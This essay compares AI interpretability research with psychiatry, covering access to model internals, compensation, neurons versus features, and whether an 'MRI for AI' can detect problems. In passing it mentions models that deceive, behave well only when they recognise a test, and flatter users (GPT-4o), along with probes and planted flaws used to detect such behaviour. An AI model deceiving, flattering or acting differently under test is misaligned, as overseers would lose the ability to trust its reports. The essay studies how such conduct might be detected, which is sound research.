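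A better defence of the ambitious aim is that nobody can predict what a basic discovery will be good for. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine that Newton or Darwin had to forecast how their theories would change the world, and could pursue only work that would be useful within ten years. The history of drugs partly supports this defence, since nobody studying orexin in 1998 set out to make a sleeping pill. This is a reason to fund some open-ended research, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much of AI safety should depend on that research.

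The two sides disagree less about what to do next than their titles suggest. Nanda's team calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't want it to stop, but would judge it by what it makes possible. Gao would judge it by how faithfully a circuit accounts for a model's behaviour. His next goal is a complete account of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. If his team achieves this and can then find or fix a fault in the model that ordinary testing missed, it will have met both standards.

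## How far AI models resemble the psychiatric case

Psychiatry's slow progress is a warning for interpretability only if its causes are also present in AI research. The table compares the two fields on seven of these causes.

| Cause of psychiatry's gap | Situation in AI research | Shared? |
|---|---|---|
| Little access to the living brain | Anyone with a model's files can read every number in them | No |
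| Crude ways of intervening | Researchers can change any number and then undo the change | Mostly no |
| Reliance on animals | Many experiments use small models or models with planted flaws | Partly |
| Slow trials | A test can take minutes, but the most capable models keep changing | Partly |
| Compensation by other circuits | Other components can take over from a deleted one | Yes |
| Vague diagnoses | Researchers have no agreed test for deception | Yes, for some harms |
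| No agreed unit of analysis | Researchers disagree over whether to study neurons, learned features or larger patterns | Yes |

Most of the differences concern how easily researchers can run an experiment, and most of the similarities concern what the result means.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison with psychiatry. Critics of interpretability usually argue from neuroscience or from complex systems in general. In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison, but with medicine as a whole. They note that understanding a disease in detail doesn't automatically produce a treatment, and that doctors used aspirin for more than seven decades before anyone knew how it worked. They still want more research on how models work, as well as separate specialists in testing and controlling them.

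### Access and control

Psychiatrists can rarely examine a living patient's brain cells, and they can't return a patient to their state before a failed treatment. Researchers who hold an AI model's files can do the equivalent of both. They can read every weight (a number set by training) and every activation (an intermediate result the model computes for a particular prompt). They can also copy the model, change the copy, compare it with the original, and discard it. The developer also knows the model's training method and data.

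Researchers can copy an AI model and change only one of the copies, which removes one of the worst problems in psychiatric trials, the differences between patients. Patients differ so much that BROADEN, a trial of brain stimulation for depression, couldn't establish whether the treatment helped. Models also have no placebo response to subtract.

AI agents can also run the experiments. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents investigate individual neurons, the small units inside a model that each compute a single number. The agents described in words what activates each neuron. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, because most random text is unrelated to a neuron's subject. But the descriptions also made it possible to write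 text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These advantages belong mainly to the companies that build the models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to this work, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether such techniques work on models with secret designs, but expects that some would.

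Better access doesn't guarantee understanding either. Ba (2025) observes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that neuroscientists have become much better at recording brain activity over the past decade but still lack a theory of how the brain's computations produce intelligent behaviour. According to the essay in The Transmitter on the exchange between neuroscience and machine learning, neuroscience's standard tools can fail even on fairly simple computing circuits.

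In 2022 one critic compared interpretability with the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain that fell far short of its goal. The critic argued that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them in the exact conditions of interest. If advanced AI is such a system, studying its internals will be a slow way to predict its behaviour in new situations.

Defenders replied that the Human Brain Project was a single case, and perhaps a badly managed one. They also argued that safety doesn't require predicting everything a model will do. Knowing whether the model is deceptive may be enough, much as a forecaster can predict a storm without tracking every molecule of air. The critic answered that deceptive intent might be one of those fine details. Probes can detect harmful requests, so some useful predictions are easy, but nobody has shown that deception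 is equally easy to detect.

### Compensation

Deleting part of a brain or a model and watching what changes can mislead researchers about what the part does, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. When researchers suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird can't sing properly. When they destroy the same region permanently, its song recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that could work without the silenced one. In language models, later components partly make up for a deleted attention head, by different amounts on different prompts.

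An experiment on mice shows how to detect a hidden backup. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its brain become active. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, activity didn't recover in time for the movement. Each side could evidently restore the other, which silencing only one side would not have revealed.

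The number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of components. Testing 1,000 components one at a time takes 1,000 experiments, but testing every pair takes 499,500. Testing every possible combination of just 100 components would take more than 10³⁰. According to The Transmitter, theoretical results show that the number of experiments needed to understand a circuit fully can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and that accepting an approximate understanding doesn't necessarily reduce it. These results describe the worst case, and trained models may be much easier to understand.

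AI Frontiers' critique points out that a model often behaves much as before even after researchers remove whole layers, and takes this as a reason to study patterns of activity across many neurons instead. The mouse experiment supports a less drastic conclusion, because there the researchers learned how the parts were organised by disturbing them in the right combinations. Compensation occurs in both fields, but it is easier to deal with in AI. Researchers can prevent it by deleting one component while holding the others at their usual values, which surgeons cannot do.

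### Small models and new models

Much interpretability research uses small models, because large ones are expensive to study and the best ones are mostly private. The small models stand in for large ones, as laboratory mice do for people in psychiatric research. They are probably better substitutes than mice, since developers build small and large language models in much the same way.

Evidence on how well findings carry over to larger models is mixed. AI Frontiers describes a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months identifying a group of components involved in one task. Those components explained less when the task's format changed slightly. Hu and colleagues, however, cite research in which the steps of a computation stayed fairly consistent as models grew, even when different components carried them out. Biecek and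 colleagues argue that a mechanism found in GPT-2, a 2019 model, is still relevant to understanding GPT-4.

If only the general method carries over, researchers have to find the relevant components again in each new model. Psychiatrists have never had that problem, because what researchers learned about dopamine in the 1960s still applies to patients today. An AI model may have a successor within months, and Biecek and colleagues complain that researchers lose interest in a model once a stronger one appears, even if millions of people still use it.

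The speed of AI experiments therefore helps less than it seems. A team that runs one test a day can run 3,650 in a decade. But suppose a result counts only if it holds on a new frontier model (one of the most capable available), and a suitable model appears every four months. The team then gets only 30 rounds of testing in a decade. The table also shows the chance of at least one success if the team tries one idea per round and each idea has a 5 percent chance of working. The four months and the 5 percent are illustrative.

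| Time available | Daily tests | Rounds on new frontier models | Chance of at least one success in those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 730 | 6 | 26% |
| 5 years | 1,825 | 15 | 54% |
| 10 years | 3,650 | 30 | 79% |

Thirty rounds is still a lot by medical standards. By the FDA's figures, the three phases of human trials take from about two to more than six years, so a decade allows at most about five consecutive attempts. At the same odds, five attempts would give a 23 percent chance of at least one success. But AI researchers may not have a decade. Google DeepMind's team considers two to five years possible, which would leave only six to 15 rounds.

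Companies can test many ideas on each new model, but the number of rounds limits how often researchers can learn from a failure and try again. Daily tests on older or smaller models are still useful if some results carry over to new ones. If one in 100 did, a decade of one test a day would produce about 36 useful results, more than the number of rounds. But researchers would have to check the results on the new models to find out which ones carried over.

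AI models may also behave differently when tested, and a control group can't correct for this as it does in psychiatric trials. Patients often improve because they are in a trial, but so do patients on placebo, so the comparison remains fair. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, researchers have no such remedy, because every comparison they set up is also a test. This makes safety harder to measure than a drug's benefit, but it is also a reason to look inside the model. Researchers would not have needed the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 if they could have trusted its answers alone.

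### Deception and the "MRI for AI"

Psychiatrists diagnose depression from symptoms that several different illnesses may share, and the label "deception" can similarly group AI behaviors that have different causes. A model that gives a false answer may lack the information, may have learned a common mistake from its training data, may be writing as a dishonest character at the user's request, or may represent the right answer internally and output the wrong one. Only the last case closely resembles lying, but the answer could be identical in all four.

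A deception probe trained on a mixture of these cases might detect none of them well. It might also respond to the topic of deception rather than the act, and so flag a model that is summarising a spy novel. AI researchers have one advantage over psychiatrists because they can plant deception in a model and test whether their tools detect it, although planted flaws may be unusually easy to find.

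Other harms are much easier to define. Anyone can check whether a model has deleted a user's files, and experts can largely agree on whether it has explained how to make a weapon. For harms like these, AI safety is closer to the parts of medicine that have a clear outcome to measure.

This difference affects how seriously to take the best-known forecast in the field. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that he would "bet strongly" on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Developers would scan a model for problems such as lying or seeking power, treat it with further training, then scan it again, as a doctor might with a patient. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

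Amodei had some reason for optimism. His company had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and teams using interpretability tools had found a planted flaw. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and he acknowledged "a gap from abstract theory to practical value". Explanation tools have since produced disappointing results, which suggests that the 2027 goal is still far off.

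Psychiatry's experience with MRI is not encouraging. A scan can show a brain tumour clearly, but no scan can diagnose depression, and aticaprant changed patients' scans but did little for their depression. The forecast therefore depends on whether a model's dangerous tendencies are more like tumours or depression. The AI Frontiers critique uses the same analogy to argue for a different kind of interpretability. An MRI scan shows which regions are active but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron, so an "MRI for AI" might also have to rely on broad patterns. The people who wrote it helped develop this approach, which they call representation engineering, and they say it has made models more honest and harder to attack. The disagreement is therefore more about which parts of a model to study than about whether to look inside it.

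Interpretability research, like brain imaging, can also produce false discoveries. In 2009 researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, probes and other common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to state how uncertain each explanation is and test it against specific alternatives.

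This fault is easier to correct in AI, because researchers can, with little effort, run the same method on a randomised copy of the network and discard any explanation that also appears there. It is harder to know whether an explanation that passes this check is the right one.

### Neurons or features

Before researchers can explain a model, they have to decide what its meaningful parts are. Neurons were the obvious choice, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a model with more concepts than neurons spreads them over overlapping groups of neurons. If that is true, researchers can't reliably identify concepts by looking at individual neurons, and they need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts into features.

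Nick Cammarata, who helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition, now thinks researchers misread it. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he blames the confusing neurons in the old image model mainly on flaws in its design and on weak tools. Almost all the neurons in the model's last layer became easy to interpret after later design improvements, with no change in its size or training data.

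Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job, when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that a further 7% have two related jobs. Many responses that seem unrelated developed from one another. A neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that benefits if models prove easy to interpret. The 90% figure comes from preliminary checks and, according to the essay, depends on what counts as one job. In a project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. The two projects used different models, tools and definitions, so the increase can't all be due to better understanding.

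Other evidence, however, supports the same conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description in terms of neurons can need no more parts than one in terms of a sparse autoencoder's features. Anthropic published similar findings in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds both to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. These seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

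The most useful objection so far concerns how many neurons a person would have to read. Tigges and colleagues, whose team included Cammarata, switched off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in parts of one model and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models and counted the neurons each one needed to process a token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons.

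Both sides could therefore be right. Each neuron might have a simple description, but a person reading one description per second would need more than three days to read the 286,000 that account for a single token. AI agents could read them faster, though someone would then have to trust the agents' summary. The increase was much smaller in some other model families, only 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite models, so size alone doesn't determine it.

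For safety, it matters more whether neurons are useful than whether they are the true units. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steered models about as well as patterns that researchers had to train. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their main advantage is that they need no labels or extra training, so researchers could try them on a new model straight away.

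Some researchers no longer expect a single unit of analysis or method to suit every case. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* says the field has abandoned hope of "One True Technique". Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that different parts of a model will need different tools. Hu and colleagues suggest treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis that evidence can overturn. They note that neuroscientists also began by studying single neurons, then moved to large groups and how their activity changes over time.

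Psychiatric researchers still disagree about whether to sort patients by diagnosis, symptom or brain function. AI researchers have a similar dispute, but they should be able to settle it sooner because they can apply rival methods to identical copies of one model and compare the results. By December 2026 they hadn't done so, and inneratom-ai was still planning a test of the 90% figure.

### Treating first and explaining later

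Doctors treated mania with lithium for decades before anyone could even partly explain how it worked. AI safety may develop the same way, with developers finding by trial and error what makes models behave well and researchers explaining it afterwards. OpenAI followed this pattern when it fixed GPT-4o's flattery. If so, slow progress in interpretability would disappoint scientists but wouldn't leave models unsafe.

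Trial and error worked in psychiatry because doctors could see the results, both good and bad. Everyone could tell when a patient's mania had stopped. The bad results harmed a limited number of people. When clozapine proved deadly, for example, its maker could withdraw it. Trial and error is less suited to three kinds of harm from AI.

Rare harms are the easiest of the three to deal with. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations would have only a 1 percent chance of catching it, and developers would need about three million for a 95 percent chance. A test that size would be far larger than any drug trial, but software can run it. The test conversations would have to resemble real use, though, and the model could still do harm often at the scale of real use. Biecek and colleagues report that ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion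 queries a day. If each were a separate conversation, a model with that failure rate would do the dangerous thing about 2,500 times a day.

Hidden harms are more difficult because a treatment can appear to work while leaving the problem in place. Developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget dangerous information, and usually judge them by whether the model can still answer questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which test scores alone would not have revealed. Studying the models' neurons helped show how the knowledge was hidden.

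When a harm is irreversible, there is no chance to try again. A company can't withdraw an open model the way a drug company withdraws a pill, because people already have copies. Meta's Llama models had passed 1.2 billion downloads by April 2025. If a model caused a large enough disaster, even a perfect explanation afterwards wouldn't undo the damage.

Trial and error also reveals little about situations unlike those already tried. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a model that learned from tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits and predicted planets' positions very accurately. When researchers trained it further to work out the force of gravity, its answers implied different laws for different sets of data. The model had learned separate rules that worked for familiar solar systems rather than the single law behind them.

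The essay's author takes this as a reason to value understanding, since someone who knows the law of gravity can predict orbits that nobody has seen. But the experiment is also discouraging for interpretability. A complete and correct explanation of that model would describe the patchwork and still give no simple way to predict what the model would do next. If large language models work in a similar way, researchers could understand a model's current behaviour in detail and still be surprised by what it does later.

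Interpretability is therefore most valuable for hidden and irreversible harms, where trial and error fails. But its tools are also hardest to test on these harms, because researchers planted most of the known cases of hidden deception. There would be better evidence that the tools work if they revealed a problem in a model's internals that nobody had planted, and investigators then confirmed it by other means before it did any damage.
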